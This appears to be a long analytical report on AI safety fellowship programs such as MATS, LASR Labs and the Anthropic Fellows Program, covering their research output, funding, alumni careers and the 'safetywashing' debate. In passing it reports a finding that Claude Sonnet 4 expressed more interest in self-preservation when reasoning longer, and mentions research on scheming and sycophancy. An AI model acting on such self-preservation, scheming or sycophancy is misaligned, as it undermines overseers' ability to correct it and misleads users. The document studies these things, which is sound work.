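People also disagree about whether fellows need to worry about catastrophe. A commenter in a related discussion argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that people can build excellent tools for alignment research without believing in existential risk. The reply was that people who don't care will tend to follow the money, which mostly isn't in alignment tools. A short training program can't control what people do after they leave, so its best way to steer them is to pick people with the right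 motives. Ngo wasn't convinced by either position. He would rather have people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, and Habryka said he could get excited about a program built around that. Ngo and Habryka, the two best-known critics in the thread, would not necessarily admit the same people.

Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies, which is somewhat reassuring. But Habryka's complaint was about recent cohorts, whose members have had the least time to leave for such jobs. A fellow's motives probably matter most after the program, when fellows choose their own research questions. During the program, a mentor usually supplies or approves the question, so a fellow who has never thought about existential risk can still do very relevant work.

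### Two papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program

The most specific accusation concerns the Anthropic Fellows Program. In a forum discussion, a critic warned applicants that, as far as the critic could tell, two of the six papers from an early cohort weren't about AI safety. Neither is an interpretability paper, because the researchers studied what models write and the probabilities they assign, without looking at the models' internal activity. The two papers can therefore show how a fellowship's topics drift, but they aren't direct evidence about the interpretability papers.

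In the first, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. Six of the 14 authors list the Fellows Program as an affiliation. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With mathematical distractions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning got longer. When the researchers gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 five distractions and let it set its own reasoning length, it got 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest. Other tasks involved predicting students' grades from misleading data and solving logic puzzles.

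The researchers also ran 15 existing tests of safety-relevant traits. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

The critic is right that most of this paper is not about safety. All five main tasks measure accuracy. Gema and colleagues give a safety reason for including them, that such failures may show training rewarding bad reasoning habits. That reason is fair, but any company that sells a reasoning model would want to know about the same failures. The self-preservation result is closer to what people usually mean by AI risk, but it takes up a small part of the work.

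The second paper is a harder case. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, list no affiliation with the Fellows Program, so its place in the cohort rests mainly on the critic's account. One of the authors, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, does appear as a fellow on the inverse scaling paper. The researchers wanted to train a model for a task without any human labels, by having it label the examples itself. Given a set of examples *D* with proposed labels, they compute a score

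*U*(*D*) = α·*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P*(*D*) measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without *I*(*D*), the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The search starts from a handful of random labels, often eight, and adds or revises one label at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

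On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on checking answers to school mathematics problems, the method matched training on correct labels. On judging which of two chatbot replies was better (the Alpaca dataset), it beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also used it to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

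The critic considered this about as direct a contribution to AI capabilities as anyone could make. The critic also said the tests have misleading names. A model can do well on TruthfulQA by knowing the facts, whether or not it is honest, and Alpaca supposedly measures harmlessness but consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as a request for a sudoku puzzle. Wen and colleagues more or less grant this point when they describe all three datasets as popular measures of what language models can do.

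Some defenders had described the paper as research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. The critic was less fair in objecting that the paper never discusses this, because Wen and colleagues begin by asking how to train models on tasks too difficult for humans to demonstrate or evaluate. In one experiment, they had a model guess a blogger's gender from a writing sample. Their method reached 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%.

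The critic's better objection was that a model can be perfectly consistent and still have bad values. One of the researchers' own tests supports this. They built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. It can draw out an idea the model already has, but it can't teach the model what a particular person wants. One commenter said the method would help with oversight only if being helpful, honest and harmless were the most natural lesson for a model to draw from good examples, and if the method found that lesson. The commenter considered these the two shakiest steps in an otherwise fairly plausible argument. The paper seems dual-use, since it addresses a real safety problem with a technique that would also help a company build better products.

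One defender of the program readily accepted roughly that verdict on both papers. The defender thought that if one paper in six isn't mainly about safety and another is dual-use, that's a good ratio for uncertain research, where projects often don't go as planned. By the defender's estimate, the world also invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety, so two papers add little to capabilities. Inverse scaling had been a research program for years and had begun at FAR.AI. The defender also questioned whether fellows who spend months on a project and find something interesting should keep it to themselves and have "nothing to show for their fellowship".

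The answer is probably no, but that last reply concedes a lot to Ngo. It means that fellows publish some results partly because they need a paper, whether or not the results have much to do with safety. The Anthropic program creates this need by asking for a public output. The critic also thought applicants deserved to know the ratio of safety to non-safety work beforehand, since they might otherwise have to decide whether to refuse a project. Six papers are too few to estimate that ratio, because reclassifying the dual-use paper as non-safety work doubles the non-safety share from a sixth to a third. A former MATS fellow remembered several projects there that were "just capabilities", though surely fewer than one in six, and wanted somebody to count them.

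### The argument over "safetywashing"

The critic then called the Anthropic papers a central example of safetywashing, a word modeled on greenwashing, and much of the later discussion was about what the word means. The defender offered two definitions. Under the first, a company advertises its safety work for good publicity, and few of the people doing the work care about existential risk. The defender said this didn't fit, because at least four of the six papers were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about it. Under the second, from a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a benchmark is safetywashed if people present it as a measure of safety when its scores closely track general capabilities. The defender admitted that TruthfulQA is such a benchmark, but denied that using it makes a whole paper safetywashing.

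The critic and the defender then disagreed about whether safetywashing had to be intentional. The critic hadn't meant to accuse anyone of deliberate deception and suggested the term "accidental safetywashing". The defender found this as contradictory as accidental first-degree murder. Another participant, who knew many of the researchers, took the word "safetywashing" as a personal attack on people who sincerely care about safety. This participant said that if the researchers' work was misguided, the simpler explanation was that they were wrong.

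A skeptic answered that safetywashing doesn't require conscious scheming. In the skeptic's view, it happens when researchers' mistakes keep favoring their employer, or when the employer's interests explain a body of work better than concern about risk does, and the researchers may never notice. The skeptic argued that anyone would be suspicious of research on cigarette safety paid for by a tobacco company, even if every scientist there believed in the work, but conceded that safetywashing is hard to judge from outside because people are good at rationalizing.

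This last definition is the most useful because it doesn't require knowing what anyone was thinking. But two papers can't show a pattern of mistakes. The history of the inverse scaling work also counts somewhat against the skeptic, because a safety nonprofit that wasn't selling a chatbot took up the question first. A fairer test would compare the projects that company researchers propose to fellows with the projects they proposed before joining the company.

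### What fellows would have worked on otherwise

None of these arguments shows what fellows would have done without a program, and the answer probably differs from person to person. Many fellows were already graduate students, and doctoral students in machine learning need conference papers anyway. A fellowship may have moved such a student's topic closer to safety without changing the preference for quick, legible results. Someone who would otherwise have spent the time as Ngo spent his internship has more to lose from a push toward publishable projects.

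Some people with doubts about these programs may never apply. One person considering the Anthropic program noticed a strong urge to do work that others would respect, and was leaning toward staying out. Every project they could think of that would fit into a short program seemed likely to do more harm than good. They also suspected that people willing to take on such projects haven't thought in enough detail about how to align systems far smarter than humans. If so, interviews with fellows will miss part of the effect, because the people with the strongest doubts won't be among them.

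The best comparison group may be the people Nanda turns down after each research sprint, since they passed the same first test as the fellows he keeps and worked on the same kinds of problems. If they later chose harder questions than the fellows did, or ones closer to the dangers that worry them, the claim that the program pushed its fellows would be much more believable. The comparison would be imperfect, since he keeps the strongest and helps some of the others publish too.

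## The case that the programs created a research community apart from universities

Some observers think the programs built a research system separate from universities, with its own training, funding and places to publish. Transformer called the result a "parallel universe for knowledge creation". In their view, the programs did not win academics over or give in to academic habits. They disagree with both the people who praise the programs for bringing safety into machine learning and the people who accuse them of chasing publications, since both groups assume that fellows ended up in the same field as university researchers.

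Kidd partly agrees. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said MATS was trying to be "somewhat of a research university" crossed with a technology accelerator. A fellow should leave with a paper, a reference from a senior researcher, and proof of having passed a hard selection process. Kidd wouldn't quite call this accreditation, but employers can use it much as they use a doctorate.

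### Two groups that studied the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose own work belongs to the older of the two groups, give the fullest history of the split in *Mechanistic?* (2024). By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference, ACL, gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

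Also in 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for their work on image classifiers. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classifier seems to rely on. The approach was new in computer vision. When Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, they moved into a subject NLP researchers had already studied for years.

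The researchers who came later were mostly from outside NLP, and some were from outside machine learning altogether. Many joined because they worried about existential risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for newcomers from outside machine learning, though they give no numbers. Until mid-2023, the newcomers still posted mostly on forums and chat servers. Many NLP researchers didn't know the forums existed, so the newcomers may have mistaken their absence for a lack of interest.

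Once the newcomers started publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old methods. Jacob Andreas joked on social media about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. NLP researchers were using probes by 2016. They later found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so they had to add proper baselines and check their findings by intervening on the model. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's view, sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because a feature can track a concept without affecting what the model does. NLP researchers had also been describing words as sparse combinations of features since 2018.

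Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering back to word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as vectors. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activity to change its behavior, and word2vec let people solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe place the refusal paper by Nanda's fellows in the same tradition because it also adds and subtracts directions. The paper's finding about refusal was still new, since nobody could have learned it from word2vec. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some of the newcomers' work went further than earlier research. Their example is the circuit that continues a repeated passage, because its discoverers explained how two components work together, while earlier researchers had mostly described components one at a time.

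Fellows probably do miss older work. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, and a fellow with 12 weeks has little time to look further back. Still, the evidence for the complaint is mostly a few social media posts, and some of them weren't about fellows. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, but Hendrycks is a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability. Transformer later reported that mechanistic interpretability trainees "don't meaningfully engage" with academic venues. The post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote was about people who study language models but ignore the ACL literature, and it didn't mention trainees. Saphra and Wiegreffe didn't compare reference lists, which would settle whether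 fellows cite less earlier work than doctoral students do.

They also sort papers by who wrote them, placing a paper in the mechanistic group if its lead authors entered the field through that group or through the alignment community. This makes sense as a description of social circles, and Nanda had written that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. But it makes the two groups look more separate than they may be, because a former fellow's papers could still count as mechanistic even if the fellow had adopted every habit of an NLP researcher.

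The separation didn't last in its original form, because NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to money and student demand: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The last line refers to student societies that discuss existential risk over meals. They point to millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noted that people about to start a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

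This is plausible, but they don't count how many NLP groups took such grants or changed topics because of them. Some groups may have adopted the label because they liked the research. In either case, academics were moving toward the newcomers, so the two groups were probably not entirely separate.

The groups did keep publishing in different places. Nanda conceded on a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023 that the newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops to NLP venues. One reason was that ACL's preprint policy, which has since changed, discouraged them from submitting. One exception is Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, whose paper on steering the open model Llama 2 won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in 2024, according to MATS.

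### Who pays, and who decides what is promising

The programs' funding is easier to separate from that of universities. US government science agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, Transformer reports, so most organizations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. It funds MATS, and Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 to LASR Labs to help people move into full-time AI safety careers.

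Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. The outlet still criticized the community its funder supports, but the connection shows how hard it is to find an observer with no stake. The $205 million also includes grants to universities, so some professors and some fellowship programs depend on the same donor.

An article in Transformer raises the concern that people who share funders, offices and friends will mistake agreement for evidence. To join the Alignment Forum, for example, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Transformer also quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to ape language research from about 50 years ago. They warned that worried researchers may read too much into a model's behavior, as hopeful ones once did with apes. Fellows who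 submit to NeurIPS are somewhat less exposed to this risk because they send their results to reviewers they don't know.

Transformer cites Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, on a case where shared beliefs may have distorted the research itself. The original essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), is mainly about the science. It compares AI models to the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules, then reviews a decade of methods, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, that raised hopes and disappointed. Hendrycks and Hiscott write only near the end that the attention the field gets should depend on its track record instead of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

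The essay gives no evidence about how grantmakers made their decisions. Hendrycks also has an interest in the outcome, since he helped develop representation engineering, the approach the essay recommends in place of mechanistic interpretability. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which he edits and his center funds, according to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*. One of the essay's main examples also weakens its charge, because it shows that at least one group in this community changed its mind in public. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority because of disappointing results.

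MATS also kept to its plan to reduce interpretability's share of the program. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that by January 2026 interpretability made up about 26% of the program, slightly less than model evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive was still calling for more interpretability research in April 2025, so a community that simply followed Anthropic would probably not have cut back.

### Professors among the authors

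If fellows worked apart from universities, few of their papers should have professors as co-authors. Neel Nanda has mentored more interpretability fellows than almost anyone, and his ML Anthology page, *Nanda, Neel*, lists 24 main-conference papers from 2023 to 2026. At least eight have university faculty as co-authors.

| Conference | Faculty among the authors | Place in the author list |
|---|---|---|
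| ICLR 2023 | Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley) | Last of 5 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Xingyi Song (Sheffield), Mrinmaya Sachan (ETH Zurich) | 4th to 6th of 7 |
| ICLR 2025 | Noura Al Moubayed (Durham) | 6th of 8 |
| ICML 2025 | Noura Al Moubayed (Durham) | Last of 3 |
| ICML 2025 | Max Tegmark (MIT) | 4th of 5 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Philip Torr (Oxford) | 4th of 5 |
| ICLR 2026 | Robert West (EPFL) | 6th of 7 |
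| ICLR 2026 | Denis Paperno (Utrecht) | 2nd of 4 |

The count is rough because ML Anthology doesn't list affiliations, so it depends on recognizing names and may miss junior faculty. The list also doesn't show which papers came from a fellowship. At least two didn't, since Nanda led the ICLR 2023 paper himself and wrote one of the NeurIPS 2024 papers with colleagues at Google DeepMind. Without those two, the share is seven out of 22, still about a third.

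In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work and the last usually supervised it. No professor is first author on any of the 24 papers. Professors are last author on only two, and Nanda is last on the other 22. Most of the professors therefore look like second advisors on projects that someone at a company supervised.

The professors seem to have become involved through doctoral students who joined Nanda's projects and brought their supervisors along. Across the whole list, including workshop papers, Torr appears only on papers with Constantin Venhoff, and Al Moubayed only on papers with Patrick Leask. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT appears only with Wes Gurnee, on two journal papers that aren't part of the count. If that is what happened, the count understates the ties to universities, because a student whose supervisor stayed out of the project adds no professor to the author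 list.

Belinkov is a special case because in 2023 he publicly asked the mechanistic newcomers to submit to NLP venues, and a year later he was writing a NeurIPS paper with Nanda.

One mentor's papers can't represent all the programs, and Nanda works for a company. Streams led by professors would presumably look different. MATS has some such streams, and Kidd named Krueger and the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio among its mentors.

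The two groups also meet outside the programs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared research agenda. Its authors include people from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and King's College London, and one who gave MATS as his affiliation. Agreeing on a list of open problems takes less work than running experiments together, but researchers in separate fields would probably not have done even that. Nanda and Tegmark also helped organize the ICML 2024 workshop for which many extension fellows were preparing papers that May.

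By August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford was treating interpretability as a single field, writing of the skepticism that "all of us in the field" face (Potts, 2025, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*). He was preparing for a meeting of academic and industry researchers. Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire had organized it, so here too the academics were joining something that others had set up.

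### Where the alumni work

At first sight, alumni careers fit the idea of a separate community better than the papers do. MATS says that 80% of its more than 527 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security, and that about 10% have co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Anthropic has hired at least 35% of its past fellows and says it has supported many others in safety work elsewhere.

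None of these figures shows how many alumni went to universities, companies, nonprofits or governments. LASR Labs names employers of each kind, including the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Act office and OpenAI, and mentions alumni doing safety research in PhD programs, but gives no numbers. A doctoral student who works on alignment can count as working in safety, so a figure of 80% could include many academics or almost none. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the MATS figure also includes independent researchers who live on grants.

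In December 2024, MATS followed up with that year's extension fellows and produced the closest thing to a breakdown of what fellows did afterward. Of the 18 who answered, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found a job. MATS puts the share at technical safety organizations at 6% in one place, and the share at established organizations at about 17% in another. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Both fellows whose first choice was to start or continue a PhD did so. So more of this small group went to universities than to AI companies. Hiring has grown a lot since then, and Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year.

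The wider alumni surveys have more respondents, but they have other problems. In early to mid-2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs, 46% of those eligible, replied to a survey. MATS found that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently. People who have left a field are less likely to answer questions about it, so the true shares may well be lower. A later survey drew 123 respondents in 2025, and MATS warns that its results are closer to an upper bound. Its employer categories also overlap. In the most recent cohort, 94% reported a link to an AI safety organization and 100% reported one to a leading AI company.

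In the only outside check, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. About a third were from MATS, and none were from LASR Labs or the Anthropic program. Clay also found that about 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He judged by eye who counted as working in safety and called the results directional. Several of the nine programs train people for policy or journalism, so the nonprofit share might be lower among interpretability fellows. People who have left AI safety also have less reason to list a fellowship on LinkedIn, so the 80% figure may be too high.

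Clay also found that 21.5% of the alumni had done more than one fellowship, and that 13 people had done both MATS and SPAR. Some people move from one program to another as a student moves from a master's degree to a doctorate. But nearly four out of five listed only one fellowship, which Clay took as a sign that the programs mostly recruit people who are new to fellowships.

### Alumni who start or return to PhDs

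Alumni at companies can still reach academics by publishing, releasing free tools and writing papers with professors, as Nanda does. But their employers have a say in what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who vetted papers, mostly for how they would make the company look. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Company researchers also rarely decide what a computer science department teaches or whom it hires. To influence those decisions, alumni usually need to be at a university or know someone who is.

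Some fellows have taken their safety work back to universities. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one person was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research from the program. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their advisor was about to offer a course on safety. This alumnus said that MATS had sped this up by more than six months and that it might not have happened otherwise. The course is the most direct example of a fellow bringing safety into a university, since it could reach students who would never apply to a fellowship. However, the example comes from a single anonymous answer, and the course hadn't started yet.

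MATS names five academic groups that alumni have joined, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Tegmark's group at MIT and David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern. These groups were already interested in safety or interpretability, so alumni who join them strengthen the parts of academia that were already most receptive to this research.

Other fellows move away from universities. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow in summer 2022, started a PhD at CHAI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. One alumnus in the survey planned to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and another said MATS had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor because they had left for a while to do unrelated work. Companies also pay far more than PhD programs. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according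 to Transformer.

MATS didn't set out to train people for universities. After the winter 2023–24 program, it said it wanted fellows to work at existing organizations, found new ones or do independent research. But Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that many people should stay in academia and get a PhD, because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average. About 15% of MATS fellows have a doctorate when they start, and others are partway through one, so MATS still depends on universities to train many of its strongest applicants.

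## How many conference papers the programs produced

Nanda's 24 main-conference papers are a lot for one mentor, but he may not be typical. No single count covers all the fellowships, and each program reports its own figures and counts something different.

### What the programs report

| Program | Period | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | To about January 2026 | Over 150 papers, 446 fellows |
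| MATS | To August 2026 | Over 215 publications, 631 alumni |
| Nanda's stream at MATS | To August 2025 | Over 30 papers, 15 top-conference papers |
| LASR Labs | 2023 | Four of five teams at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR |
| LASR Labs | 2024 | All five papers at NeurIPS workshops |
| LASR Labs | Spring 2025 cohort | Half of the papers at NeurIPS |
| Anthropic Fellows | One early cohort | Over 80% of fellows produced papers |
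| Anthropic Fellows | Later update | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published |
| SPAR | All rounds | No total; "most projects" lead to papers |

MATS's citation count grew quickly in 2026. Around the start of the year, MATS reported over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. By August it had over 17,000 citations, and its website now gives an h-index of 59, which means that at least 59 of its publications have at least 59 citations each. Citations rose faster than publications, partly because older papers continue to be cited.

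MATS uses "publications" broadly, though. It lists 18 from mid-September to mid-November 2026, and only about three are mainly about a model's internals. Others cover detecting AI training from a data center's power use, or whether AI agents can judge how long they have been working. One is an essay on sharing wealth after human-level AI, for which MATS names no fellow.

MATS also counts papers that only one fellow worked on. A well-known paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, including one MATS fellow. MATS's list of summer 2024 output includes a benchmark of AI research skills whose paper has 23 authors, again including one fellow. Listing such papers is reasonable, but they are weak evidence of what a fellowship can produce by itself.

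None of these totals includes a separate count of interpretability papers. Mechanistic interpretability made up about a fifth of the projects in MATS's Summer 2023 program, half of the presentations the following winter, and about 26% of the program in January 2026. If a fifth to a half of 150 papers were on interpretability, that would be 30 to 75 papers. The range is wide because MATS measured the share differently each time.

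Nanda reported that by August 2025 he had mentored about 50 junior researchers and supervised over 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 top-conference papers, apparently among the MATS papers, and noted that many of the MATS papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

The LASR Labs figures suggest that its papers moved up from workshops to main conferences. In 2024 it had only workshop acceptances to report. Its later advertisement mentions an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, which only a small share of the conference's papers receive, and it has listed three main-conference papers from that year. But LASR Labs runs only a handful of teams at a time, so one or two reviewers' decisions can change its percentages a great deal.

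Anthropic's best-known figure, 80%, has come to cover fewer cohorts over time. In its 2026 advertisement, Anthropic applied it to "previous cohorts". Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* applies it to the first cohort alone, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* applies it to "one of our earlier cohorts". The figure also counts people rather than papers, and fellows share papers. Six fellows worked on the inverse scaling paper, so it alone could add six people to the 80%. The critic of the early cohort counted only six papers in all.

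SPAR may produce the most write-ups of any program. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) announced more than 90 projects from a single round, though Kairos counted 80 for that fall. If most of them led to a paper or preprint, that round produced at least 40 write-ups. SPAR says ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some of its work but doesn't say how much.

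### One mentor's list, entry by entry

Duplicate entries can inflate a paper count. Nanda's page on ML Anthology has 46 entries: 24 main-conference papers, 18 workshop papers and four journal papers. Seven of the workshop papers have the same title as a main-conference paper, or one that differs by a letter. Three more look like early versions with different titles. For example, *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory* has the same three authors and the same subject as *A Toy Model of Universality*, which appeared at ICML a few months later. Another workshop paper is listed twice, with slightly different authors. Removing these duplicates leaves seven workshop papers and a total of 35 distinct works, about a quarter fewer than the number of entries.

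The 24 main-conference papers pass this check. Two are from 2023, seven from 2024, ten from 2025 and five from ICLR 2026. The list has no papers from ICML or NeurIPS 2026, so the total is probably higher by now.

Working out which of the 24 papers came from a fellowship is harder, because ML Anthology doesn't reproduce acknowledgments, where fellows usually thank the program. Nanda wrote two of the papers outside the program, which leaves 22.

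Separate evidence links ten of the 22 papers to MATS. Nanda has described the papers on refusal, hallucination and transcoders (a relative of sparse autoencoders) as work by his fellows. MATS lists Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Adam Karvonen as fellows, and together they led four more. Josh Engels, another former fellow, is the second author of an eighth. The last two are tagged "mats" in a spreadsheet by Alice Rigg, who skimmed the titles of about 4,000 ICLR 2025 submissions and noted the ones that looked relevant to interpretability.

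Between 10 and 22 of the papers came from fellows, probably close to 22. By August 2025, ML Anthology's list would have included 17 main-conference papers. Removing the two excluded papers leaves 15, the same number Nanda gave. The match would be surprising if many of these papers had nothing to do with his fellows, though it could be a coincidence, since he may have counted a different 15.

### Papers with several claimants

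Even a paper that certainly involved a fellow may be credited to several institutions. Leask's two main-conference papers with Nanda, for example, also have a Durham professor as a co-author, so MATS, Durham and Google DeepMind could each correctly count them.

People also move between the programs. Joseph Bloom, for example, supervised the sparse autoencoder paper *A Is for Absorption* for LASR Labs after his own MATS fellowship, so MATS can fairly claim to have trained the supervisor of a paper that LASR Labs can count as its own. Hardik Bhatnagar, one of the paper's authors, has since become a MATS fellow.

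Mentors' lists overlap, so adding them up counts some papers two or three times. Nanda's page lists 24 main-conference papers, ML Anthology's page for Arthur Conmy lists seven, and its page for Joseph Isaac Bloom lists four. Together they have 35 entries but only 30 different papers, and one benchmark for sparse autoencoders is on all three lists. Some of the 30 have no known link to a fellowship.

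### Publication rates by cohort

The only breakdown by cohort comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses of MATS admissions dated May 10, 2026. They use application records, mentors' private ratings and an internal publication tracker, so they almost certainly come from MATS or someone working for it. References to "project memory" and automated tests suggest that an AI coding assistant did part of the work. The written summaries aren't reliable. According to one, alumni credited MATS with improving their skills less often than with connections or a stronger résumé, but in the table above it skills come first, with 32 mentions against 30 for résumés and 24 for connections.

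A table in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the number of fellows in the tracker with at least one publication. A separate table gives the answers MATS received from alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Both tables split most cohorts into two rows, which the table below combines.

| Cohort | Fellows in tracker | Published, by May 2026 | Survey respondents | Published, by late 2025 | Top-conference paper, by late 2025 |
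|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | – | – | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 65% | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2025 | 73 | 77% | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% | 33 | 36% | 18% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% | – | – | – |

Across all cohorts, 35 of the 106 survey respondents (33%) reported a paper at a top conference. This is the best available estimate of the share of MATS fellows who have a paper at one, but like the survey's job figures, it's probably too high. MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which lowers the figure, but this error is smaller. Neither table separates interpretability papers from papers on other subjects, and the tracker's figures count conference papers and preprints together.

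The most recent cohorts look much worse, mainly because they have had less time to publish. The winter 2026 program ended in late March, about six weeks before the date on the analyses. The effect is clearest for the summer 2025 fellows. 36% reported a publication in the survey sent as their program was ending, and by the following May the tracker had one for 59%. The two groups weren't quite the same people, but the survey should have overstated the cohort's publication rate, and its figure was still far lower.

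Main-conference papers take longer still. *A Is for Absorption* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. According to Rigg's spreadsheet, the team also submitted it to ICLR 2025, where reviewers scored it 8, 3, 8 and 6 out of 10. It didn't appear there, and only reached the main NeurIPS conference at the end of 2025. In a survey in summer 2025, the team could have reported a workshop paper but not yet a top-conference one.

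Fellows from winter 2025 had published slightly more often than those from winter 2023–24, who had a year longer to do it, so time doesn't explain all of the difference between cohorts. The longer extension may be one reason. MATS numbers its cohorts in pairs such as 8.0 and 8.1, and the second number in each pair seems to mark fellows who stayed for the extension. For summer 2025, 75 of the 96 fellows are listed under the second number, close to the proportion Kidd gave. Across the four cohorts with fellows listed under both numbers, 75% of those who apparently stayed had published, compared with 59% of the others. Some of that gap must come from selection, because MATS gives extensions to fellows whose projects look promising.

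### The share of all interpretability papers

One team has made a rough count of the interpretability papers at the three conferences, which is needed to work out the programs' share. The team used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, covering all 55,794 accepted from 2019 to 2026, apart from NeurIPS 2026. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and 657 of those as interpretability. The team then searched the full texts for affiliations and acknowledgments, and credited MATS as the main organization behind 48 safety papers, more than any other organization on its list. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42.

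MATS probably accounts for between 3% and 7% of the 657 main-conference interpretability papers, and the other programs would add a little. The upper figure assumes that all 48 MATS papers were about interpretability, which is surely too high because much of MATS works on other things. The lower figure counts only Nanda's 22 possible fellowship papers. The total includes papers from 2019 onward, before any of these programs existed, but this barely changes the estimate because only about 5% of the safety papers appeared before 2023.

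The estimate could be too high or too low. The search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, so it missed some credits. The team also counted a fellowship as the host even if only the acknowledgments mentioned it, which favors MATS over the companies whose staff supervised the work. If every affiliation is counted, Google DeepMind comes first, with 107 papers. The estimate also depends on how interpretability is defined, since the team put general work on explaining AI decisions in a separate category.

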